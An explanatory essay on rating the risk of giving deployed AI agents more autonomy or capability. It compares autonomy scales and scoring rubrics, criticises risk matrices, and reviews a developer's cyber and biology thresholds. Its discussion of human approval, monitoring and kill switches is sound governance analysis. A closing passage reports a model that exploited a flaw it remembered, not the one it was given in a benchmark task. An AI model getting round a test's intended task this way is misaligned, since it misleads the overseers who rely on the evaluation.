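# Rating the Risk of Giving Deployed AI Systems More Autonomy or Capability

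## Autonomy, capability and what a risk rating claims

A risk rating for an AI system is a label or score for how likely the system is to cause harm in a given use and how bad that harm would be. Organisations rate a system when they first deploy it and again when they change it. A deployed system tends to start by only making suggestions, then act once a person approves, and later act alone, while its supplier replaces the underlying model with stronger ones. Each increase in autonomy or capability is a step-up, whether somebody decided on it or it happened unnoticed. The safeguards, trials and approvals that a step-up needs usually depend on its rating.

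### One deployment, two changes

Suppose a software engineer uses a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on her computer. In spring, she approves every command before it runs. By summer, she is tired of approving commands and turns on a setting that approves them all automatically. In autumn, the supplier replaces the model with one that can handle longer and harder tasks. Nothing else changes, so the agent has the same passwords and can reach the same files as in spring.

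The summer change raised the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person directing, approving or watching each action. The autumn change raised its capability, meaning what it is able to do. Some AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Neither change affected the agent's authority, meaning the actions it is permitted to take and the data and systems it is permitted to use. Authority can also change on its own. For example, giving the agent the password to the company's customer database while the engineer still approved each command would raise its authority without changing its autonomy.

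The three interact. A database password matters little until the model can write a working database script. So the autumn upgrade extended what the agent could reach in practice, although nobody gave it new permissions.

The summer change is an ordinary one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The product asked for manual approval by default, so part of the rise may just be people changing the settings to suit their preferences. Experienced users also kept watching the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

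### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they grade it by the role left to the user. To illustrate the levels, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and give the agent the same request at every level, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

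| Level and role | What the user does | The same request at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and drives the work, and calls on the agent for help | The user searches and reads; the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, hands it the reading and keeps the data analysis |
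| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes | The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user can request changes but cannot take over |
| 4. Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The agent chooses its own datasets, asks for an access key and has the user confirm the report's format |
| 5. Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent researches, analyses and writes the whole report without asking anything |

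The word "approver" can mislead here. The engineer approved every command in spring, which puts her near the bottom of the scale, because a level 4 approver hears only about blockers and consequential actions. She did not become an observer in summer, since she could still interrupt the agent and redirect it. The word "user" can also mislead. For Feng and colleagues it may mean another AI system, so an agent that collaborates closely with its "user" may have no person involved.

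Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. A capable agent can still consult its user before each action, and a weaker one can run alone on a simple, well-scoped task. The five scenarios are sketches rather than experiments, but some usage data also suggest that autonomy can change separately from capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases, and that if capability alone had caused it, turn length should have jumped at each launch.

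Calling autonomy a "design decision" probably overstates the case a little. In Anthropic's account, the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy that an agent exercises. That fits the engineer's case better, because the developer supplied a setting, she turned it on, and how often the model stops to ask questions also made a difference. The word is also used in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of definitions and tests, treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it one more capability. Even the test that Feng and colleagues propose comes close to treating autonomy as a capability. Testers run the agent alone, add help from a user round by round until it passes a success threshold, and set the autonomy level according to the help it needed. This measures the least supervision with which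 the agent succeeds, which may be quite different from the supervision it gets in a deployment.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a review procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and the grade caps the autonomy they may allow. They then weigh impact, reversibility and accountability, and choose an allowed level from A1 to A5. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could pursue that goal unsupervised (C4), but the company keeps it under supervision (A3) because an unchecked repair can corrupt data that other systems use. Its component agents rate only C3 individually and reach C4 when connected, so a system can gain capability without any new model. A second system could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but the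 company limits it to giving advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the part is down the well. The cases show that a company can hold autonomy below capability, but Zheng and colleagues give no counts of harm for either system, so we can't tell how much harm this prevented.

### Why an autonomy level is not a risk level

Graded scales of this kind are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea teleoperators dealt with how a person and a computer share control of a machine, and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels grade how much of the driving a car does. Such scales describe who does what, but how much harm follows depends heavily on what the system can affect and whether anyone can undo what it does.

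*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) therefore adds a second axis, agency, which is close to authority as defined above. At the lowest level, a model only drafts from text it is given. The next levels are, in order, using safe local tools, reading outside sources, and making changes that are easy to undo, such as a pending case note. The top level covers changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries to an internal dashboard has high autonomy but can do little damage. Mistakes are more serious in a tool that sends out a formal notification whenever an official tells it to, even though that tool has low autonomy.

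Safin and Balta also insist that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Approving a payment, for example, doesn't make it easier to recall. The ExxonMobil scale mixes the two, since its level A3 requires that a person approve an action, that the action be reversible, or that some mitigation be in place. Two companies could therefore both report "level 3" but differ in whether mistakes can be reversed.

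In Anthropic's data, more autonomous actions are not always riskier. The company had Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are Claude's impressions of isolated actions, some of which may have been simulated, and Anthropic treats them as useful only for comparison.

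In a 2025 paper cited by Safin and Balta, Mitchell and colleagues argue instead that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy. This is plausible for a single task with fixed authority, because a person who sees fewer actions catches fewer errors, but it doesn't help much in comparing different tasks. Even on a single task, a change in autonomy level can make little difference to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money by itself after one click of approval poses similar risks to one that needs no click.

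### What a rating has to fix

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and adds that assessors judge likelihood over a specific time frame, such as the next six months.

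Suppose that one command in 100,000 does harm, say by deleting files that somebody needed. The engineer's agent runs 100 commands a day, so the chance of harm on a given day is about 0.1%, and "low" sounds like a fair word for it. In a year of 250 working days the agent runs 25,000 commands. The chance of at least one harmful command is then 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^25,000, or about 22%. If 200 engineers at the company work this way, their agents run 5 million commands a year, and the company should expect about 50 harmful ones. The agent and its error rate are the same in all three cases. What changed was the period and the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which harm could occur. (The 22% treats commands as independent. If errors come in clusters, bad years are rarer and worse.)

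A risk rating also needs to specify severity. If each of the 50 harmful commands costs $200, the value of an afternoon's work, the company loses $10,000 a year. If one of the 50 instead wipes a production database, at a cost of $500,000, the company loses about $510,000 from the same number of harmful commands.

A risk rating also depends on whether it counts safeguards. Inherent risk is the risk an activity would pose with no controls or other mitigating factors in place, according to a definition that InterPARES Trust, a project on digital records, takes from a 2009 security handbook. Residual risk is what remains with the controls in place. If engineers who approve each command stop 45 of the 50 harmful ones each year, the inherent figure is 50 a year and the residual figure is 5. When everybody switches to automatic approval, the residual figure rises to 50 and the inherent figure stays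 the same. A company that records only inherent risk would therefore leave its rating unchanged after the summer switch, although actual harm had risen tenfold. If the new model in autumn errs half as often, 25 harmful commands remain, which is half the summer figure but still five times the spring figure.

One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* counts only risk responses that an organisation has documented and performed, so a safeguard that exists only on paper does not lower the residual risk. Inherent risk is hard to observe, because most systems already have safeguards and people rarely run a risky system without any to measure its risk. Anthropic estimates that 80% of tool calls come from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. For most deployments, inherent risk is therefore an estimate, while residual risk could in principle be measured.

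*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk worldwide, gives an idea of what full terms look like. It fixed the period at five years, defined each level of severity, and set out two scenarios. The top level of severity, catastrophe, meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations merely continued their existing practices, and for 5 with pragmatic mitigations in place. Without the scenario, a reader would have learned very little from "more than 10%". The percentages record what experts believe, as Saeri and colleagues say, and nobody has checked them against observed frequencies.

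### Labels and quantities

Most ratings are labels such as low, moderate and high, or numbers used as labels, rather than percentages. They often come from a scoring rubric. These ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank cases without measuring the distances between them. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed framework for assessing AI harms, treats this as an advantage, because people can often rank a financial harm and a psychological one even though it may be impossible to say how far apart they are.

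When a risk rating does arithmetic on its labels, the ranking of cases can depend on numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose a form multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 4. A case with likelihood 3 and severity 2 scores 6, and a case with likelihood 1 and severity 4 scores 4, so the first looks worse. If the top severity level is renamed 10, the levels keep the same order, but the second case now scores 10 and looks worse than the first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, describes a real framework that multiplies its factors into a score between 1 and 64. The reviewers could not tell how the developer arrives at the score for each component. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) takes a more careful approach. Its overall score for a medical answer is the worst severity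 in any category, and it reports the number of categories separately instead of adding it to the score.

Mean severity ratings can also hide differences in the estimated chance of catastrophe. In the expert survey, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference may not be real, but the means would not show it even if it were.

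Unlike a rating of "low", a count over a known exposure can be compared numerically with others. Fifty harmful commands in 5 million is twice as bad as 25 in 5 million, and another team can compare its own count with these. Numbers don't guarantee a good assessment, though. NIST warns that quantitative assessments lose much of their rigour when subjective judgements are buried in them. It also warns that different experts could reach significantly different results in a qualitative assessment unless the organisation defines each level very clearly or illustrates it with examples. And no amount of harm can show that a rating of "low" was wrong until somebody says how much harm "low" stands for.

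Anyone who rates the engineer's two changes, or judges someone else's rating of them, has three questions to answer. Which facts and rules should determine the rating? What evidence justifies it if, say, the agent has run for a month without trouble? And is the rating meaningful, in that a second reviewer would give the same one and steps with higher ratings do more harm?

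## Describing a step-up and scoring it with a rubric

Reviewers can't rate a step-up without a specific description of it. "The refund agent will become more autonomous" is too vague because it leaves out how much money the agent may pay out, who could stop a payment, and what the new arrangement replaces.

An online shop might use an agent to handle 2,000 refunds a week. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, works out what the shop owes and prepares the payment. An employee now approves every refund before it is paid. The shop wants the agent to pay refunds below $50 without approval and keep asking for approval on the rest. If 1,500 refunds a week are below $50 and average $30, the agent will pay out $45,000 a week without anyone checking the individual payments.

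### What to write down first

| What to record | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Action class | Refunds of any size | Refunds below $50 (larger ones stay as they were) |
| Limits | An employee's approval | $50 per refund, $100 per customer per month, $10,000 per day |
| Systems reached | Order database, customer messages, and the shop's payment system, where the agent's own login can issue refunds | The same |
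| Who can stop an action | The employee, before payment | Nobody before payment; a shift manager can switch the agent off |
| What can be undone | Everything up to the employee's click | After payment, the shop can only ask for the money back |
| Comparator | | Employee approval of every refund, as employees actually do it |

The action class comes first because one agent can work at several autonomy levels at once. After the step-up, the shop's agent pays refunds below $50 on its own and waits for approval on larger ones. Rating "refunds below $50" instead of "the agent" saves the reviewer from blending the two levels into one score. The $50 rule covers only payments, so the shop should also decide whether the agent may refuse a refund without approval. A wrong refusal costs a customer money.

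An agent can keep to a $50 limit on each refund and still pay out more in total, either by paying the same customer $49 ten times or by splitting a $400 refund into nine parts. The table therefore also has limits per customer and per day.

Reviewers judge the step against a comparator, which here is the arrangement it replaces. The wording "as employees actually do it" matters because 2,000 approvals at 20 seconds each take about 11 hours a week, and an employee who has stopped reading them provides less protection than the written procedure suggests.

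*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and IT systems, proposes a similar record called an operational assurance contract. For each level of autonomy, the contract lists the permitted tools, the evidence the agent needs before it acts, the checks it can't bypass, a budget for its actions, and the duties for rollout, rollback and audit. The shop's table doesn't cover evidence, but the shop could require, for example, that the agent find a matching order and a delivery record before it pays. The contract is the survey's own synthesis, so it works as a checklist, but Bilal and colleagues don't present it as a tested safeguard.

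They also separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it. This distinction determines the refund agent's rating on at least one published form.

### Twelve scores and a tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives companies a form for rating the agents they build. A reviewer records the type of agent, picks one of five user roles, from operator to observer, and scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. The form also has two checklists that don't affect the result. One checks whether the system counts as an agent, and the other covers extra risk factors, such as payment processing, that help select the recommended controls.

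| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is in the loop for every action | The agent acts, and a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 1 | 3 |
| Decision scope | One specific task | One domain or function | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps with possible domino effects | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 1 | 1 |
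| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or modifies content | Executes transactions | 3 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The whole enterprise, or public-facing | 2 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
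| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partially reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Orchestrates fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the company's most valuable data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions, or by inference | 1 | 1 |
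| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Multi-tool or external paths | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 19 | 21 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Blast radius is scored 2 in the table because a repeated error would affect one department's budget, but a reviewer could give it a 1 because each refund concerns one customer, or a 3 because the agent deals with the public.

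Three rules turn the scores into a tier:

- High: any dimension scores 3, or the user's role is level 5, the observer.
- Medium: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Roles at levels 3 and 4 also lift a borderline low case to medium.
- Low: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The refund agent is already in the high tier before the step because it can execute transactions, so its tier stays the same even though its autonomy score goes from the bottom of the scale to the top. The step also makes employees observers for small refunds, which would be enough by itself to put the agent in the high tier.

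The tier determines which controls a system needs. Low-tier systems need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. The medium tier adds controls such as a kill switch and enhanced monitoring, and the high tier adds outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval. The shop therefore needed all the high-tier controls even while an employee checked every payment, and it needs no more when the checking stops. A step-up likewise adds no controls for any other agent that already has a 3 anywhere on the form, because its tier can't rise.

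The result depends heavily on the score for action authority. The agent gets a 3 before the step because its own login can issue refunds and the approval screen only holds them back. If the agent instead drafted each refund and the employee's login released it, the agent would only be proposing refunds, and a reviewer could fairly score its authority 1. The total before the step would then be 17 with no score of 3, the tier would be medium, and the step would raise it to high. The description should therefore include whose login releases the money, since in this case that determines whether the step changes the tier.

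ARC's worked examples don't settle the matter. In one, Liu and colleagues give a transaction agent that executes purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises. Its total is 15, which puts it in the medium tier. By the rubric's wording, it should score 3 for action authority and be in the high tier.

### An average with no effect

In practice, the highest of the twelve scores determines ARC's tier. Any score of 3 makes the tier high, and a highest score of 2 makes it medium, whatever the average. The only remaining case is twelve scores of 1, which average exactly 1 and make the tier low. Liu and colleagues write that averaging helps to separate medium from low, but under their published rules it can't, and for the same reason a "borderline" low case never arises. The observer rule rarely changes the tier either, since a reviewer who calls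 the user an observer has usually scored autonomy 3 already.

Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 531,441 combinations. One is rated low, 4,095 are medium, and the other 527,345, or 99.2%, are high. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, so this isn't a forecast of how many will be rated high. But the illustrative profiles also lean high. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are rated high, three medium and none low. Even a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is rated medium, because it remembers the session and can see confidential code, although Liu and colleagues expect such a tool to be low in their guide to coding assistants.

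The high tier covers totals from 14 to 36, so very different totals get the same rating. For example, the refund agent's total goes from 19 to 21 without changing its tier.

### Multiplying impact by autonomy

Another approach is to multiply how bad an error could be by how little supervision the agent has. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a preprint on risk management for banks, use this formula:

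R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, the largest financial or operational harm that a wrong output could cause, rated from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, rated from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool that reads internal data has a weight of 0.5, one that reads outside data 1, one that makes reversible changes 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, 5. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in tier 1, the highest-risk tier. Those that score at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in tier 2, and the rest are in tier 3.

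The refund agent has two tools that read internal data and one that pays out money, so T is 0.5 + 0.5 + 5 = 6. Its impact is about 5, which the preprint illustrates with a system that advises a person who makes consequential decisions. Before the step, A is 1 and the score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. After the step, the best match for A is 4, where exceptions go to a person and nobody reviews routine actions. This raises the score to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 6 = 14.4.

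The score nearly triples to 14.4 after the step-up, but the tier again stays the same because 14.4 is just short of the 15.2 cutoff. This formula puts the agent in its lowest tier both times, whereas ARC puts it in the highest of three tiers both times.

The rating is also sensitive to small changes here. With an impact of 6 instead of 5, the score after the step would be 16.8, in the middle tier. A reviewer might well choose 6, because the description of impact 10 includes having no human confirmation. Removing approval therefore seems to raise both impact and autonomy, so the formula counts the missing approval twice. Counting it also conflicts with Narayanan and Nagaraj's name for R, the inherent risk score, because inherent risk excludes safeguards and human review is a safeguard.

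The cap on T usefully limits how much tools can add to an agent's score. If the formula added I × A to an uncapped tool total, an agent that only searches documents but has 60 tools for doing it would score 32, and 30 of those points would come from the tools. Under the published formula it scores 9.2. But adding tools can still raise an agent's tier. Five more tools for looking things up would raise the refund agent's score from 14.4 to 15.4 and move it up a tier, although it couldn't pay out any more money than before. Narayanan and Nagaraj claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but their proof shows only that tools can't lift an agent out of the lowest tier when the rest of the score is near zero.

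The cut-offs are 40% and 75% of the maximum score. The preprint tests its framework on 17 simulated agents, so no record of losses supports these cut-offs.

### Two more ways to combine scores

*Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, multiplies four factors: how much the business depends on the system, its autonomy, its access permissions, and the worst harm that one failure could plausibly do. The refund agent might reasonably score 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 before the step and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 afterwards, out of a possible 81. Autonomy rises only to 2 because the agent acts within fixed limits.

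The document gives no numerical cut-offs, so the score of 16 can't be converted into a tier. It does describe a shop's chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules, which it rates as medium risk. After the step, the same refund agent is therefore high risk on one form, in the lowest tier on another and medium on a third, so readers learn very little from a "medium" rating if the company doesn't name the form.

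The scale and arithmetic also contain errors. The text describes a five-point scale but shows one with three points. It scores an agent that can change access policies at 3, 2, 3 and 3 and gives the product as 48 instead of 54. No four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. These errors are easy to correct, but they suggest that few people worked through the example before publication. The Cloud Security Alliance gives better advice when it tells reviewers to keep the four separate scores, since two systems with the same product can have very different weaknesses.

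*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) uses a weighted average to score single actions while the agent is running, so the shop could use it to decide which refunds to hand to an employee. A language model, with help from people when it is unsure, scores the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility, in each relevant context. The weighted average of these scores is then scaled to run from 0 to 100. With the sample cut-offs, the agent goes ahead alone below 30, takes precautions from 30 to 60, and hands the action to a person above 60.

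An average can hide a serious problem. Suppose an action scores 0.1 on nine equally weighted dimensions and 1.0 on reversibility, because nobody can undo it. The average is 0.19, or 19 out of 100, and the agent proceeds without asking. To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the scores are spread. On their optional scale from 0 to 100, this action scores 54 for concentration, and they advise reviewing the outliers when the average is low and the spread is high. But the sample cut-offs use only the average, so an organisation that copies only those will miss cases like this one.

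Their design can also produce step-ups in the agent's autonomy without anyone filling in a form. The software stores earlier decisions, and in their example, after a user repeatedly approves sign-ups to websites, later low-risk sign-ups go through without approval.

### What goes wrong when labels become numbers

All these methods do arithmetic on ordinal labels. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that adding and subtracting require a scale with equal intervals, such as temperature, and that multiplying requires one with a true zero, such as weight.

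In the impact-times-autonomy formula, moving the refund agent from A = 1 to A = 4 multiplies the main term by four. That would be correct if unapproved refunds did four times as much harm as approved ones. If the same five levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, another scheme that Krisper lists, the factor would be eight. If employees currently catch nine wrong refunds in ten, the real factor is ten. The shop could estimate the real factor by counting the refunds that employees reject and checking a sample of those they approve, but it can't work it out from how the levels are numbered.

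Much of the criticism of such scores comes from work on risk matrices, which are tables with frequency on one axis, severity on the other, and a priority such as "medium" in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is range compression, where very different risks get the same label, as in the extreme case of ARC's high tier.

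A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second would get a higher severity rating, making it high risk and the first medium. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

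This kind of mistake is most likely when frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe. Cox found that in such cases a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. A matrix with four cells shows why. Let likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counted as high, and let risk be their product. A hazard is rated low if both are low and medium if one is high. Consider only hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 for each has a risk of about 0.14 and is rated low, while one with 0.6 and 0.15 has a risk of 0.09 and is rated medium. Every hazard rated low has a risk of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has a risk below that. A manager who dealt with the medium-rated hazards first would always put smaller risks ahead of larger ones, and would do better by tossing a coin.

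Spending limits tend to produce this pattern. The shop lets its agent make many small payments alone and keeps the few large ones for employees. Suppose that each week the agent wrongly pays 15 refunds of $30, and each month an employee wrongly approves one refund of $600. The small mistakes cost the shop $450 a week and the large one about $140 a week on average, although most people would find the large one more alarming and it might well score higher on a matrix.

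The problem extends beyond old engineering standards. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), who work at Australia's weather bureau, still list perverse outcomes and a lack of objective ways to check warnings among the difficulties.

### Why use a rubric at all

Krisper would abandon risk matrices and instead estimate a range for each factor in real units, simulate many combinations, and compare the resulting spread of losses with what the organisation is willing to bear. This is practical for the refund agent, because the shop knows how many refunds it pays and most of the harm can be measured in dollars. It is much harder for an agent that advises patients or screens job applicants, where the harms have no common unit and perhaps nobody has counted the errors. Krisper accepts that his method, like a risk matrix, can't account for a factor that everyone forgot.

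A rubric helps keep teams from forgetting things. Each team answers the same twelve questions, including dull ones about memory and how data can leave the system. Without those questions, a team excited about its refund agent might never ask what happens to a mistaken payment. The organisation would get this benefit even if it ignored the total scores.

Taking the highest score also has an advantage over averaging. One of ARC's examples is a decision-support system that only gives advice but handles regulated data. Its average of 1.42 looks harmless, but its 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the high tier. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. That seems right for the first review of a new system, where missing a danger may be far worse than spending some time on a needless review.

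They also raise the objection that the rule may be too strict, citing the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They reply that early scrutiny helps good products to last. That doesn't address the more practical worry that a label shared by nearly every system wouldn't help a review board decide where to spend its time. Reviewers may also start to distort the scores. Krisper reports that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and on this form a single 2 in place of a 3 can take a system out of the high tier.

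For a step-up, the form is most useful when a review board compares the copies completed before and after the change. The refund agent's two forms differ only in autonomy, which rises from 1 to 3, so the board has to decide whether to let payments below $50 go out with nobody watching. A company could keep ARC's tiers for new systems and also require separate approval for a rise in any dimension. The refund agent would then get a review even though its tier stayed the same.

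Comparing forms would not catch a capability step-up. If the shop replaced the agent's model with a much stronger one and changed nothing else, all twelve ARC scores would stay the same, because none of them measures what the model can do. ARC calls for a reassessment after a change in capabilities, but the reviewer would enter the same numbers. The impact-times-autonomy score would not change either. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle a new model outside their formula, by suspending the agent until it passes its tests again, with no exceptions in the two riskier tiers.

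## How AI developers rate gains in dangerous capability

The refund shop's forms can't show that a new model is stronger than the old one, so the shop has to rely on the company that built the model. Large AI developers rate gains in only a short list of dangerous abilities. They describe a threshold in advance, test each new model, and decide whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, they add safeguards and choose who gets access.

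AI developers are concerned with far larger harms than a wrong refund. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could stay below every threshold and still cost the shop $10,000 a week. A top rating for cyberattack ability is also almost no help in predicting how the model will handle refunds.

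### From a threshold in words to a test score

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It adds an ability to the list only if there is a plausible path to harm and tests can measure the ability. The harm must also be severe, require advanced AI, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, while a model at the Critical threshold opens a new one. These are the thresholds for cyberattacks:

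| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, prevent misuse before outside release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguard and security standards for this level |

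A hardened system has extra protections against attack. Both Critical conditions require the model to work with little or no human direction, so the ability to act alone is part of the capability rating. Whether the model is allowed to act alone in a given deployment is a separate decision.

OpenAI defines these thresholds in words, so it picks an indicative score for each test, often that of an expert at the 80th percentile. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, shows how this works in biology. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It assumes that a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it tests how well the model can troubleshoot experiments.

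| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

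The last column is there because Astra refuses some of these questions, and a refusal doesn't show that it lacks the answer. On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra exceeds the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused or only partly answered 16. Counting all 16 as successes gives 90%. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both figures are above the threshold. But if Astra could only have guessed at those 16 questions, it would have got about four of them right and scored 70%, which is below the threshold.

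Astra passes two of the four thresholds on its plain scores, and three if refusals count as successes. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too well on them for the results to separate stronger models from weaker ones. On the remaining two tests, Astra is above one threshold and below the other. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change that conclusion.

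No formula turns such results into a rating. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### Astra's cyber rating

OpenAI first publicly rated Astra's cyber ability on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal tests. The post names no tests and gives no scores, so outsiders could judge only OpenAI's response. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools.

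The framework has no "cannot rule out" level. If it counted as Critical, the 2025 text would call for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified its standards for that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls while many other tasks stayed paused. This is a looser rule than the written one, because OpenAI was still defining the new requirements while some of the work went on, though one can defend it as a halt to everything that was not yet safe enough.

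OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was its first model to get that rating. This time OpenAI published evidence, and it added more in the system card two days later.

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is its most impressive score but the least useful evidence of its capability. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But the flaws were already public, so Astra may have learned about them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one, from 2024, that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used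 two previously unreported flaws.

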